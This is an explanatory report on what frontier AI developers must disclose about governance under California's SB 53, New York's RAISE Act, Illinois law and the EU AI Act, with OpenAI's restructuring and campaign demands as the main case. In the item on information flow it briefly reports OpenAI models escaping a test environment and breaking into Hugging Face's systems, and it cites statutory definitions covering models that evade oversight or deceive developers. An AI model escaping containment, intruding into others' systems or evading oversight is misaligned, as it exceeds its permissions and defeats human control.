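# What Frontier AI Companies Must Disclose About Their Governance, and What Campaigns Still Have to Ask For

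## Who must disclose, who is asking, and what counts as governance disclosure

A frontier AI developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Since 2025, laws in the United States and the European Union have required these companies to publish documents about how they manage severe risks or file them with an authority. Governance disclosure is information about how a company makes decisions: who oversees safety, what they can decide and who can overrule them.

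American state law defines the frontier by computing power. Under California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), a frontier model is one trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, and a frontier developer is anyone who has trained such a model or begun to. The count includes later training on top of an earlier model, so a company cannot stay under the threshold by building a model in stages. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. Alphabet's revenue therefore counts toward the total for Google's AI laboratory. A well-funded start-up with a frontier model but little revenue is not "large", so SB 53 does not require it to publish a frontier AI framework, the document in which a developer explains how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks.

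The statute defines "catastrophic" risk narrowly, as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control. The definition does not cover job losses or biased outputs.

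Several developers have a governance body, meaning a board, trust, committee or nonprofit whose job is to oversee the company's safety decisions. At OpenAI, a nonprofit controls the business. The business is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' interests with a stated public purpose. At Anthropic, a trust elects directors to the company's board. Such bodies exist because the people who decide whether a model is safe enough to release usually work for a company that earns money by releasing it.

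Outsiders cannot easily tell whether a governance body can resist that pressure, and OpenAI's restructuring shows why they ask. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *Delaware secures structural reform and action on safety from global AI leader* (2025), OpenAI first proposed to end its nonprofit's oversight of the for-profit business, but changed the plan after the attorneys general of Delaware and California intervened. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that under the final terms the nonprofit board's Safety and Security Committee can stop the release of a product. In the same article, Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen called the nonprofit's control "illusory", saying there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. Both statements can be true, since a committee may hold a power and never use it. The terms also let the same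 people fill both boards for up to a year, after which at least two of the nonprofit's directors had to be off the company's board.

Much of the pressure for disclosure comes from campaign groups. Not For Private Gain, a coalition that opposed OpenAI's original restructuring plan, counted 20 concessions that the two attorneys general won. Its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) called the outcome a substantial improvement on the first proposal, though still contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission. In an update, the coalition again ranked highest the requirement that the new company's directors consider only the mission when making safety and security decisions (Not For Private Gain, 2026). European groups have concentrated on verification. In an open letter described in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain asked the EU to build the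 capacity to check what developers report about their computing use and test results.

### Two kinds of information

The American coalition and the European groups want different kinds of information. Suppose a company tests a new model and finds that it could help a novice make a dangerous pathogen. An outsider would learn from information about risk management what result counts as dangerous, how the company ran the test and which safeguards it added. Information about authority would show whether a safety committee can hold the model back when the chief executive wants to launch it, and whether the chief executive can then replace the committee. A company can publish hundreds of pages on its tests without explaining the committee's powers.

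Legislators wrote the AI laws mainly to obtain information about risk management. SB 53 lists ten topics that a frontier AI framework must address, and only one is "internal governance practices", meaning the practices that ensure the company carries out the rest. A developer could answer by naming a committee and describing its reviews. The statute does not require it to say who appoints the committee's members or who can overrule them. Another topic is the review of risk assessments before a decision to deploy a model. A full answer would name whoever has the authority to make that decision, but a developer could answer vaguely by describing only the review.

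The EU's Code of Practice goes further. Developers can voluntarily follow it to show that they meet the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that developers that sign the code must assign four responsibilities: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance. They must also give the people in these roles enough staff, money, information and computing power. The study focuses on the measure that assigns the roles because it most needs clarification. Even when an organisation chart names the executive who oversees risk, it may not show whether that executive can stop a launch.

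Many campaign demands are about authority, so a company can often answer them with a true statement that does not address the demand. For example, if a campaign asks whether a company's safety board has real power, the company can reply that it publishes a framework and complies with SB 53.

### Four sources of disclosure

What a company has disclosed, and how easily it could stop, depends on why it disclosed it. There are four sources.

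- Statute. SB 53 obliges a large frontier developer to publish its frontier AI framework on its website.
- A voluntary code with legal effect. Developers that sign the EU code must give the AI Office, the European Commission body that supervises general-purpose models, their full safety framework within five business days of confirming it, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).
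- Commitments negotiated with officials. The California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) with OpenAI records that the nonprofit will keep control of the new public benefit corporation.
- Purely voluntary publication. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, an early framework of this type, in September 2023, when no law required one.

A statute binds every company in its scope until legislators change it. A developer may decline to sign the code, but must then show in some other way that it meets the AI Act. A negotiated commitment applies only to the company that made it, and the California memorandum has two parties, OpenAI and the state's Attorney General. A company can usually withdraw a voluntary publication whenever it likes.

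The most informative public facts about who holds authority at OpenAI came from negotiation rather than from any AI-specific law. Officials in two states had leverage over a charity that wanted to restructure, and they used it to settle who controls the company and what its safety committee can stop. Such leverage is rare, and a campaign cannot count on the next company needing an attorney general's consent.

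### Public and regulator-only disclosure

SB 53 requires both public disclosure, which anyone can read, and regulator-only disclosure, which goes to an authority that keeps it confidential. A large frontier developer must post its framework online. It must also send California's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk from using its models inside the company. The statute exempts those summaries from the state's public-records law, so the office can refuse a request for them.

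SB 53 lets a developer redact its public documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, provided that it describes what it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow. These reasons apply far more readily to a security flaw or a dangerous test result than to the rules for appointing a committee. They carry some weight against demands for records of past decisions, since an account of a blocked launch might reveal an unannounced product.

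Europe relies heavily on disclosure to regulators only. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests to developers on 24 August 2026. In November, the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more detail about recent safety incidents, including how each company had changed its practices in response, according to a news report that Uuk summarises. A spokesperson described the questions publicly, but the answers go to the Commission.

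A confidential filing can still protect the public if the authority has the staff and skill to test it. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, describes SB 53 as a system in which companies design their own risk practices and disclose the evidence behind them, and government bodies verify what they report. So far, verification is the weaker part. The European open letter argued that the most demanding EU duties rest on developers' own declarations. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites research by Pour Demain, one of the letter's sponsors, which judged the AI Office's projected staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. Pour Demain campaigns for stronger enforcement, so its estimate is not neutral. Still, a campaign that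 accepts regulator-only disclosure is relying on the regulator to examine what companies file.

### From voluntary frameworks to law

These duties grew out of voluntary commitments. The White House secured safety commitments from seven leading AI companies in July 2023 and from eight more that September, according to a fact sheet that Longterm Wiki reproduces. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies agreed to publish frameworks for managing severe risks. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047 later that year and signed the less strict SB 53 on 29 September 2025. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* lists what SB 53 left out, including annual independent audits and a duty to build in a full shutdown capability. In SB 53 the legislature acknowledged that the major developers already published frameworks voluntarily, but found that "not all developers are providing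 reporting that is consistent and sufficient". The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* repeats the finding almost word for word. Neither text includes company names or figures, so the finding is better evidence of why legislators acted than of how large the gaps were. It also concerns risk frameworks, and neither legislature made a similar finding about safety boards or trusts.

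### Who the laws cover

The three state laws share the same thresholds but start on different dates. California's took effect on 1 January 2026, and New York's and Illinois's follow on 1 January 2027 (DLA Piper, 2026). New York's governor signed the final version of its law on 27 March 2026 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026), and Illinois's governor signed that state's law on 7 July (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026).

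Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the framework and audit duties both begin on 1 January 2028, so Illinois law will not require companies to publish a framework in 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) gives the 2028 date for both duties, but DLA Piper mentions the later start only for the audit duty.

The EU's duties for general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025. The Commission can enforce them from 2 August 2026, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). Models on the market before the duties began have until August 2027 to comply. According to Lawfare, a separate EU proposal to delay the rules for high-risk AI systems does not directly affect these enforcement powers. The AI Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk", which triggers its strictest duties,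 if its training used more than 10^25 operations. That threshold is a tenth of the American one and has no revenue test, so a developer can face the EU's strictest duties without being covered by any of the three state laws.

California's thresholds may also change. The state's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027, and every year after that, whether to update the definitions, though only the legislature can amend them.

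| Regime | Who is covered | Threshold | Date of effect | Authority in charge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Frontier developers, with more duties for large ones | More than 10^26 training operations; "large" means over $500 million in revenue the year before | 1 January 2026 | Office of Emergency Services; Attorney General |
| New York, RAISE Act | The same, for models developed, deployed or operating in the state | The same | 1 January 2027 | New office in the Department of Financial Services; Attorney General |
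| Illinois, Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act | Frontier developers, with more duties for large ones | The same | 1 January 2027; frameworks and audits from 1 January 2028 | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security; Attorney General |
| European Union, AI Act | Providers of general-purpose models, with more duties for models that pose systemic risk | Presumption of systemic risk above 10^25 training operations; no revenue test | 2 August 2025; enforcement from 2 August 2026 | European Commission, through the AI Office |

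## Breaking a campaign demand into items that can be checked

A company can answer a general call for transparency with almost any document, and nobody can say whether it complied. Campaigners can check the answer only if they name one governance body and the specific facts they want about it. The ten items below cover what an outsider needs to know to judge whether such a body has real power. Most of the examples come from OpenAI, because its restructuring, a trial and several campaigns have revealed many details about its Safety and Security Committee.

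### The ten items

1. The founding document in full. This is the text that creates the body and gives it its powers, such as a trust agreement, a committee charter or a board resolution. Anthropic's trust agreement, which campaigners want the company to publish, is an example. A summary does not satisfy this item, and neither does a published document that relies on an unpublished one. Under OpenAI's agreements with the attorneys general, the committee's powers must match its earlier practice. Not For Private Gain traced that practice to a board resolution of September 2024, which OpenAI has kept private.

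2. Its members, and who appoints and removes them. A full answer gives names, terms of office, who makes the appointments and who can dismiss a member early. Companies often find the names easiest to publish. In OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), a letter to California's attorney general, the company listed eight independent directors with their past jobs. A reader who knows that a committee member once ran a large company still does not know whether the chief executive can dismiss that member.

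3. Their financial interests and ties. The answer should list each member's shares in the company and stakes in its suppliers, customers and competitors, along with the rules for stepping aside from a decision. The word "independent" is a poor substitute, because the company may set the test itself. OpenAI's company board decides whether a relationship compromises a director's judgment. The company's 2025 letter counted Adam D'Angelo as independent. According to the *OpenAI Report Card*, a campaign scorecard from October 2026, evidence from Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI showed that D'Angelo held a personal stake in the chip maker Cerebras, as did two of OpenAI's top executives. OpenAI had signed a $20 billion contract with Cerebras. The stake does not prove that D'Angelo put it ahead of the mission, but the label gave outsiders no way to ask.

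4. The decisions it can take or block. A company should list the decisions and publish the wording that makes the body's view binding. "Oversees safety" could describe a veto or a right to hear a presentation. OpenAI's committee can halt a release, but it also has a wider right to approve the company's actions on "safety and security". Aguilar and Bracy (2026), in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status*, point out that the company's articles of incorporation leave the phrase undefined. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the right covers a training run or a military contract.

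5. The information the company must give it. The document to look for is a rule that says which incidents and test results must reach the body, and how quickly. A right of access is weaker, because members have to know what to ask for. OpenAI's nonprofit has a right of access to the company's research, models and employees. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. That September, Not For Private Gain still did not know whether the committee had heard about the earlier containment failures.

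6. Who can override, amend or dissolve it, and by what vote. Only the removal and amendment clauses, with their voting thresholds, settle this. A company can mislead by describing one route and omitting another. In its 2025 letter, OpenAI wrote that the nonprofit could remove the company's directors "at any time, for any reason". Under the certificate of incorporation filed that October, a two-thirds vote of shareholders can remove them too, although the other shareholders cannot remove more than a third of the board in any 12 months. OpenAI may not have settled this rule when it wrote the letter, which warned that details were still open. Even so, anyone who relied on the letter would have overestimated the nonprofit's control.

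7. Its staff and budget. The answer consists of numbers: how many people work for the body, who employs them and how much it can spend. OpenAI's company must give the nonprofit the staff and resources it reasonably needs, under a support agreement that OpenAI has not published. Total headcount can mislead as well. The nonprofit has hired people to run its grants, but Not For Private Gain found no public evidence of any staff dedicated to overseeing the company.

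8. The record of when it used its powers or was overruled. A useful record gives the date, the decision and the outcome, and includes the times when the company went ahead anyway. Zico Kolter, who chairs OpenAI's committee, testified in May 2026 that it had formally requested a delay to a model twice. Its requests for more information had delayed others, and Kolter reported no pushback. This is good evidence that the committee uses its power. Without the dates and reasons, nobody can judge whether it intervened over serious dangers or minor gaps in paperwork.

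9. How employees can reach it. The company should publish its whistleblowing policy in full and say whether a report can reach the body without passing through management. Announcing a hotline, as OpenAI did in its 2025 letter, leaves both points open. In October 2026 three dismissed OpenAI safety employees wrote publicly to the committee and two other oversight groups. Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, warned that colleagues no longer knew where the line was between acceptable conduct and grounds for dismissal. OpenAI says that the three broke its policies on sensitive information, the Associated Press reported that month. Whichever account is right, employees need to know in advance which reports the rules protect.

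10. Outside verification of the other nine. This means a report by someone outside the company who has read the contracts and minutes, with a statement of what they examined and who paid them. Companies may point to outside testing of their models instead. In OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November 2026, the company announced that Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce would evaluate its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring. Such work can uncover a dangerous model, but it does not confirm who can dismiss a committee member. The attorneys general are better placed to check that, since OpenAI's leaders must meet their offices regularly, but the content of those meetings is not public.

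### The letters of April and May 2025

The early campaigns against OpenAI's restructuring asked for a mixture of facts, reasons and changes. In an April 2025 open letter, written before OpenAI dropped its first plan, Not For Private Gain (2025) gave the attorneys general of California and Delaware 13 questions to investigate. Several closely match the ten items. The coalition asked which directors had conflicts of interest, whether any would receive shares in the new company, who would sit on its board, and who could act if the company harmed humanity.

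The coalition also asked for reasons, such as why safeguards that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had praised to Congress in 2023 had since become obstacles. A company can answer such a question with an explanation that nobody can check. The coalition partly avoided this problem by also asking what analyses the board had done and what information it had received before approving investments that depended on the restructuring, since those answers can be checked against documents. But the coalition addressed its questions to officials, so OpenAI could have answered all of them without telling the public anything.

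On 5 May OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control after all. In a second letter, Not For Private Gain (2025) replied that the company had not explained what "control" meant. The coalition's argument shows why "control" is too vague for a demand. By default, a shareholder with most of the votes can elect directors but does not run the company. If the nonprofit fired directors for favouring profit, their replacements would still have to balance the mission against shareholders' interests and might make the same choice. The coalition therefore asked for the company's certificate of incorporation to include a duty to put the mission first. It proposed enforcing this duty either by giving the nonprofit stronger powers, including the power to fire directors and executives, or by some other means.

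OpenAI's letter of 15 May answered a separate petition from nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations, but it addressed some of the same issues. The company disclosed that the nonprofit alone would appoint the new company's directors and could block a sale or a change of mission. OpenAI also wrote that the petitioners' legal positions echoed those of its competitors, but its tone was different in private. Obsolete's *What OpenAI Told California's Attorney General* quotes an email in which OpenAI offered members of the petitioning coalition a partnership built on "trust, transparency, and shared goals".

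### The August 2025 open letter

Not For Private Gain, the watchdog The Midas Project and the EyesOnOpenAI coalition then organised a joint letter to OpenAI itself. EyesOnOpenAI includes more than 60 philanthropic, labour and nonprofit organisations. Encode (2025), a youth-led advocacy group, reported more than 100 signatories, including the Nobel laureates Geoffrey Hinton and Oliver Hart, the law professor Lawrence Lessig, the former OpenAI director Helen Toner and nine former OpenAI team members.

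The signatories asked seven questions. OpenAI gave no public reply at first, and most of the answers came in October, through its corporate filings and its agreements with the attorneys general. The table lists each question with the item it belongs to and what Not For Private Gain could establish by September 2026. OpenAI defines AGI, or artificial general intelligence, as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work.

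| Question to OpenAI | Item | What became public |
|---|---|---|
| Will it keep its legal duty to put the charitable mission first? | Founding document (1) | Yes for safety and security decisions, otherwise no |
| Will the nonprofit lose power? | Decisions (4) and overrides (6) | It appoints the company's directors, shares the power to remove them and approves safety and security decisions, whose scope is unclear |
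| Do the nonprofit's directors have financial conflicts? | Financial ties (3) | The company must have a conflict-of-interest policy, but has not published its details |
| What will happen to the caps on investors' profits? | None | OpenAI removed the caps without publishing their details |
| Will it commercialise AGI? | Decisions (4), in part | The nonprofit has no separate right to govern AGI, and Microsoft's rights no longer exclude it |
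| Will it keep to its charter? | Founding document (1) | The company adopted the charter, but did not put its promise to stop competing with a safer project into the certificate of incorporation |
| What is in the operating agreement between the nonprofit and its subsidiary? | Founding document (1) | OpenAI had not published it by May 2025, and the later contract on the committee's approval right is also private |

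The letter was better at asking for basic legal facts than at testing how oversight works in practice. None of its questions concerned the nonprofit's staff, the record of its decisions, employees' access to it or outside verification. The question about profit caps matters a great deal to a charity that was entitled to the profits above them, but the answer would not show whether a safety committee can stop a launch.

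### Campaigns since the restructuring

The restructuring gave campaigners something more precise to ask about. Under the agreements with the attorneys general, OpenAI's company must publish a report on its progress toward the mission at least once a year. In September 2026 Not For Private Gain listed eight topics for the first one:

- the scope of "safety and security" decisions (item 4);
- when the committee had used its authority, together with the unpublished board resolution (items 8 and 1);
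- the committee's money, staff and access to technology, with specific numbers (item 7);
- how the committee learned of safety incidents (item 5);
- how directors who sit on both boards manage their two sets of duties (item 3);
- how the company decides that a director is independent (item 3);
- whether the nonprofit's powers and the committee's rights would survive a sale of shares to the public (item 6);
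- how OpenAI would carry out its promise to stop competing with a safer project that was close to building AGI (none of the ten).

This list is much easier to check than the one from April 2025. Campaigners knew which documents to request because the published agreements referred to them. The agreement with Delaware's attorney general, for instance, cites the written resolution on the committee's powers. Anyone drafting a similar demand for another company can search its public filings for references to unpublished charters, policies and contracts.

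The list still omits outside verification and employees' access to the committee. Not For Private Gain had partly addressed verification in November 2025, when it urged the attorneys general not to rely only on OpenAI's own account of its compliance. It also wanted them to require the committee to document important safety decisions as it made them.

In 2026 EyesOnOpenAI took its demand to a different authority, asking the US Securities and Exchange Commission to make OpenAI disclose its governance risks in full before selling shares to the public. Writing as members of the coalition, Aguilar and Bracy argued that investors needed to understand a company controlled by a nonprofit that must put its mission above the share price. They also pointed out that the nonprofit could sell its entire 26 percent stake and still control the board, because its control comes from a separate class of stock.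 Investors and safety campaigners would need the same documents to check that claim, even though they want opposite things from the nonprofit.

A separate campaign has addressed employees' access to governance bodies. In 2025 the AI Whistleblower Initiative, a nonprofit that supports people who raise concerns inside AI companies, called on leading developers to publish their whistleblowing policies. The Future of Life Institute, which grades developers in its AI Safety Index, reported in the summer 2025 edition that only OpenAI had published its policy in full. The index scores the quality of a policy separately from its publication, which is sensible, since a company can publish a policy that protects almost nobody. The index also asks about a company's legal structure, which overlaps with the items on the founding document and the body's powers. Its remaining governance question concerns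 a company's record with employees who speak up, which is harder to establish from documents the company chooses to release.

### Demands that publishing cannot meet

The signatories of the August letter complained that OpenAI was making a deal on humanity's behalf without letting them "see the contract, know the terms, or sign off on the decision" (quoted in Al-Sibai, *Top AI Experts Concerned That OpenAI Has Betrayed Humankind*). OpenAI could have met the first two demands by publishing documents, but letting the public sign off would have required changing who makes the decision.

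Campaigners can tell a demand for disclosure from a structural demand by asking whether the company could comply by releasing facts that already exist. If the directors or shareholders must first change something, the demand is structural. Public Citizen, which argues that OpenAI's for-profit business runs its nonprofit rather than the reverse, has called for the nonprofit to be dissolved. Nonprofit Quarterly reported that EyesOnOpenAI has asked for a new, independent nonprofit whose board could monitor OpenAI's commercial operations. OpenAI could not meet either demand by publishing information.

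Some similar requests are different kinds of demand. In April 2025, Not For Private Gain asked for a board with enough staff and money to oversee OpenAI, which is a structural demand. Its 2026 request for the committee's staff numbers is a demand for disclosure, which OpenAI could meet even if the committee had no staff.

A company may also change its structure without answering the disclosure demands. In September 2026, about six weeks before a deadline in the agreements, OpenAI appointed the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano as the second director to sit only on the nonprofit's board. The *OpenAI Report Card* objected that the other nine of the nonprofit's 11 directors still sat on both boards. The appointment may strengthen the nonprofit, but it did not reveal what the committee can block or how many people work for it.

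If a campaign demands a new structure and the publication of an existing document together, the company can reject the structure on arguable grounds, such as its duties to shareholders, and never explain why it has not published the document.

### Reasons for withholding

Companies have four main reasons to keep governance information private: trade secrets, security, confidentiality promised to investors, and legal risk. Each is legitimate for some information, but they apply more strongly to some of the ten items than to others.

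A trade secret is valuable because competitors do not know it. A rival developer gains nothing from learning that a two-thirds vote can remove a director, a threshold OpenAI disclosed in a public filing. Staff numbers are similarly hard to defend as trade secrets. A support agreement might contain prices or technical details, but the company could black those out. The case for secrecy is strongest for the record of decisions, but a company could publish an entry about a delayed product after the launch.

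A company may have to withhold a report to its safety committee for security reasons if the report describes dangerous test results or unfixed flaws. It can still publish the rule that says what must be reported, because the rule contains no such details. The risk of threats or bribery is a weak reason to withhold the names of the people with the deciding vote when those names are already public, as they are for OpenAI's boards.

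Confidentiality promised to investors can cover parts of the founding document and some financial interests. OpenAI has partly disclosed one such interest, the nonprofit's warrant, which is a right to receive additional shares if the company's share value rises at least tenfold within 15 years. OpenAI has published this condition but not the number of shares. Not For Private Gain raises the concern that the warrant gives the nonprofit a reason to prefer speed when the public would benefit from caution. The partial disclosure lets outsiders see this incentive but not measure it. Confidentiality is a much weaker excuse for hiding an investor's power to override a safety body, because a company that advertises the body's authority should not conceal who can override it.

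Directors may also object that their personal finances are private, but OpenAI's conduct toward its critics makes that objection harder for the company to use. In its legal battle with Musk, OpenAI subpoenaed at least seven nonprofits that had criticised it, according to NBC News' *OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits* (2025). One subpoena went to Tyler Johnston, the founder and only employee of The Midas Project. *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI* (Field, 2025) dates its delivery to 19 August, about two weeks after the open letter. The nonprofits called the subpoenas intimidation. The Decoder reported that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, denied this and said the company was looking for conflicts of interest and links to competitors. Such ties are at least as relevant to judging a director who votes on safety as they are to judging a critic.

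Legal risk is the most serious of the four reasons, because opponents can use a company's statements against it in court. In its May 2025 letter, OpenAI declined to answer all of the petitioners' legal arguments in detail and noted that Musk's lawsuit had raised some of them. A written explanation of why a committee delayed a model could help someone who later sues over that model, and it might reveal confidential legal advice. An outside reviewer's report would raise similar worries. Publishing an existing trust agreement or voting rule carries less risk, since the text binds the company whether or not it is public. Withholding information does not remove the risk, because litigation can still make it public at a time the company did not choose, as happened to OpenAI with Kolter's testimony about the two delays and the evidence of the Cerebras stakes.

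## What California's SB 53 requires a developer to publish

All of SB 53's publication duties are in one section of state law, which Public.law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* reproduces in full. A large frontier developer must write a frontier AI framework, post it prominently on its website, put it into practice and comply with it, so a company that ignores its own framework breaks the law. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly committee that examined the bill, said in Bloomberg Law's *California Lawmakers Beef Up AI Safety Bill Over Tech Opposition* (2025) that companies define their own safety protocols, make them public and then have to follow them.

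### The ten topics of a framework

The framework must describe how the developer approaches ten topics, numbered below as in the statute's paragraphs (a)(1) to (a)(10). These numbers do not correspond to the ten items for a governance body.

1. Building national, international and industry standards into the framework.
2. Setting and assessing thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk.
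3. Applying safeguards based on the results.
4. Reviewing the assessments and safeguards when deciding whether to release a model or use it extensively inside the company.
5. Using third parties to assess risks and safeguards.
6. Updating the framework, including what triggers an update.
7. Protecting unreleased model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, from theft or tampering.
8. Identifying and responding to critical safety incidents.
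9. Instituting internal governance practices to make sure the company carries out these processes.
10. Managing catastrophic risks from the company's own use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around oversight.

SB 53 sets no minimum standard for any of these. In the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis of the nearly final bill dated 11 September, committee staff wrote that developers only have to explain "whether and how" they assess, mitigate and manage catastrophic risks. On that reading, a developer that never uses outside assessors could comply with paragraph (a)(5) by describing that choice.

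### What "internal governance practices" covers

Paragraph (a)(9) reads in full: "Instituting internal governance practices to ensure implementation of these processes." The developer has to describe its approach to this, but does not have to name a governance body, list its members, set out its powers or explain who can override it.

The wording is narrower than it looks. A practice can be a monthly meeting or a sign-off form, and a company can have both without having a governance body. "These processes" are the risk-management processes in the rest of the list, so the paragraph is about keeping the risk programme running. If a compliance team checks each test against the framework, the company could describe that team without mentioning the trust or board committee above it.

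A campaigner could reasonably argue for a stricter reading, because the practices must "ensure" implementation, and nobody can judge whether a committee's review does that without knowing what happens when the committee objects. But the rest of the section weakens this argument, because legislators listed the particular facts they wanted. For example, they required the transparency report to state which languages a model supports.

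SB 53 requires a developer to describe its governance practices and its approach to using third parties. Summaries can make the law sound more demanding than that. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* says frameworks must "specify internal governance structures" and include independent assessments. A reader who relied on that description would think the law had already met several campaign demands.

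Paragraph (a)(4) comes closest to item 4, the decisions a governance body can take or block. It covers extensive internal use as well as release, which matters because a model can be dangerous before any customer can use it. But a company could write that "leadership reviews the safety team's findings before each launch" whether or not anyone except the chief executive can stop the launch.

Paragraph (a)(5) is the nearest to item 10, outside verification, but it covers only third parties who assess models and safeguards.

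The duty to comply with the framework also affects what a company will want to put in it. If the framework requires a committee to approve every launch, launching without approval is a violation. If the committee only "advises" on launches, the company can overrule it and still comply. A specific promise is therefore worth more to the public under SB 53 than it was when frameworks were voluntary, but company lawyers have more reason to advise against making one.

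### Reviews and changes

A large frontier developer must review its framework at least once a year and update it "as appropriate". It does not have to publish the review, so outsiders may have nothing new to read in a year when the framework does not change.

If the company makes a material change to its frontier AI framework, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The statute does not define "material", and a change can take effect before the public learns of it. The section also does not require the company to keep old versions online, so anyone who wants to compare versions should save copies.

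Under this rule, it matters where a company writes down a governance promise. If its framework gives a safety committee the power to delay a release, removing that power would very likely be a material change, which the company would have to explain publicly. If the power appears only in a private committee charter, SB 53 does not require the company to announce its removal. A campaign that cannot obtain the charter could therefore ask the company to write the committee's main powers into the framework.

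### The transparency report

A frontier developer must publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. Every report must give the developer's website, a way to contact the developer, and the model's release date, supported languages, types of output, intended uses and any general restrictions on use. A large frontier developer must also summarise its catastrophic-risk assessments, their results, how far third-party evaluators were involved, and the other steps it took to fulfil its framework. The developer can put all this in a system card, the longer document that companies often publish with a new model.

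The last of those summaries could reveal something about a governance body. If the framework promises a committee review before each launch, that review is a step taken to fulfil the framework, so the report should mention it. But the company could do so in one sentence, without saying whether the committee had objections.

SB 53 also requires a report only when a company deploys a model, meaning it makes the model available to third parties for purposes other than development or evaluation. The required reports therefore cover only models that passed the company's review, and they leave out a governance body's strongest interventions, such as permanently blocking a model.

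### What goes only to the state

Companies use their most advanced models internally before releasing them, and SB 53 keeps information about that use confidential. Large frontier developers must send summaries of internal-use risk to the Office of Emergency Services every three months, unless they specify another reasonable schedule in writing. The office must limit access to staff with a specific need to know.

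Frontier developers must also report critical safety incidents to the office within 15 days of discovering them. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The definition of a critical safety incident is narrow, and a theft of model weights counts only if it results in death or injury. If a model deceives its developer, that can count even when no one is hurt, but only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

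Incident reports and covered employees' whistleblower reports are exempt from public-records requests, as the internal-use summaries are. From 1 January 2027 the office must send the legislature and the governor an annual report on the incidents it has reviewed, and the Attorney General must send them one on whistleblower reports. Both annual reports will contain only anonymised and aggregated information, so they will not show how a particular company's safety committee responded to an incident.

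### False statements and redactions

SB 53 bars frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their frontier models or about how they manage that risk. Large frontier developers are also barred from making such statements about whether they have implemented and complied with their frameworks. A large developer faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, and only the Attorney General can sue to enforce it.

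The ban also covers statements outside the documents that SB 53 requires, such as a blog post or a written reply to a campaign. If a company falsely told a campaign that its safety committee could block any release, the Attorney General could argue that the company had misled the public about how it manages catastrophic risk. That argument would be much harder to make about a false statement of a director's shareholdings, which have a weaker connection to risk management.

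The ban exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable under the circumstances. This exception might protect a company that misdescribed a committee's powers because of an honest and understandable mistake about its charter, but it would not protect a deliberate lie. The greater limitation for campaigners is that a company can avoid the ban by declining to answer, so the ban is more useful for testing an answer than for getting one.

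A company may redact its published documents to protect trade secrets or security, or to comply with another law. It must explain each redaction, as far as the reason for it allows, and keep the full text for five years. The section does not assign anyone to check whether a redaction was necessary. In a letter quoted in the committee's September analysis, trade groups including the California Chamber of Commerce and TechNet still objected to having to justify redactions.

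This rule is little help to someone seeking a committee charter, because a company has to explain redactions only in documents it publishes under SB 53. The law doesn't require a company to publish the charter, so it can withhold the charter entirely without giving a reason.

### Whistleblower protection

SB 53 also has rules on how employees can raise concerns, which is part of item 9. Its strongest protections are for "covered employees", those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. According to the text in AGORA, a developer may not prevent a covered employee from reporting certain concerns to the Attorney General, a federal authority or a manager, or retaliate against one who does. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the developer has violated SB 53's transparency rules, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial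 danger to the public from a catastrophic risk.

A large frontier developer must also run an internal channel through which covered employees can report such concerns anonymously, and it must give the person who made the report a monthly update. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except any whom a report accuses of wrongdoing. *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, a detailed legal analysis from LawAI, treats the quarterly reports to the board as the channel's most important feature.

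SB 53 does not require the company to share those reports with a governance body outside its board, such as trustees who elect directors. The company must tell covered employees about their rights, either by posting a notice at work or by writing to them each year, but it does not have to publish its whistleblowing policy.

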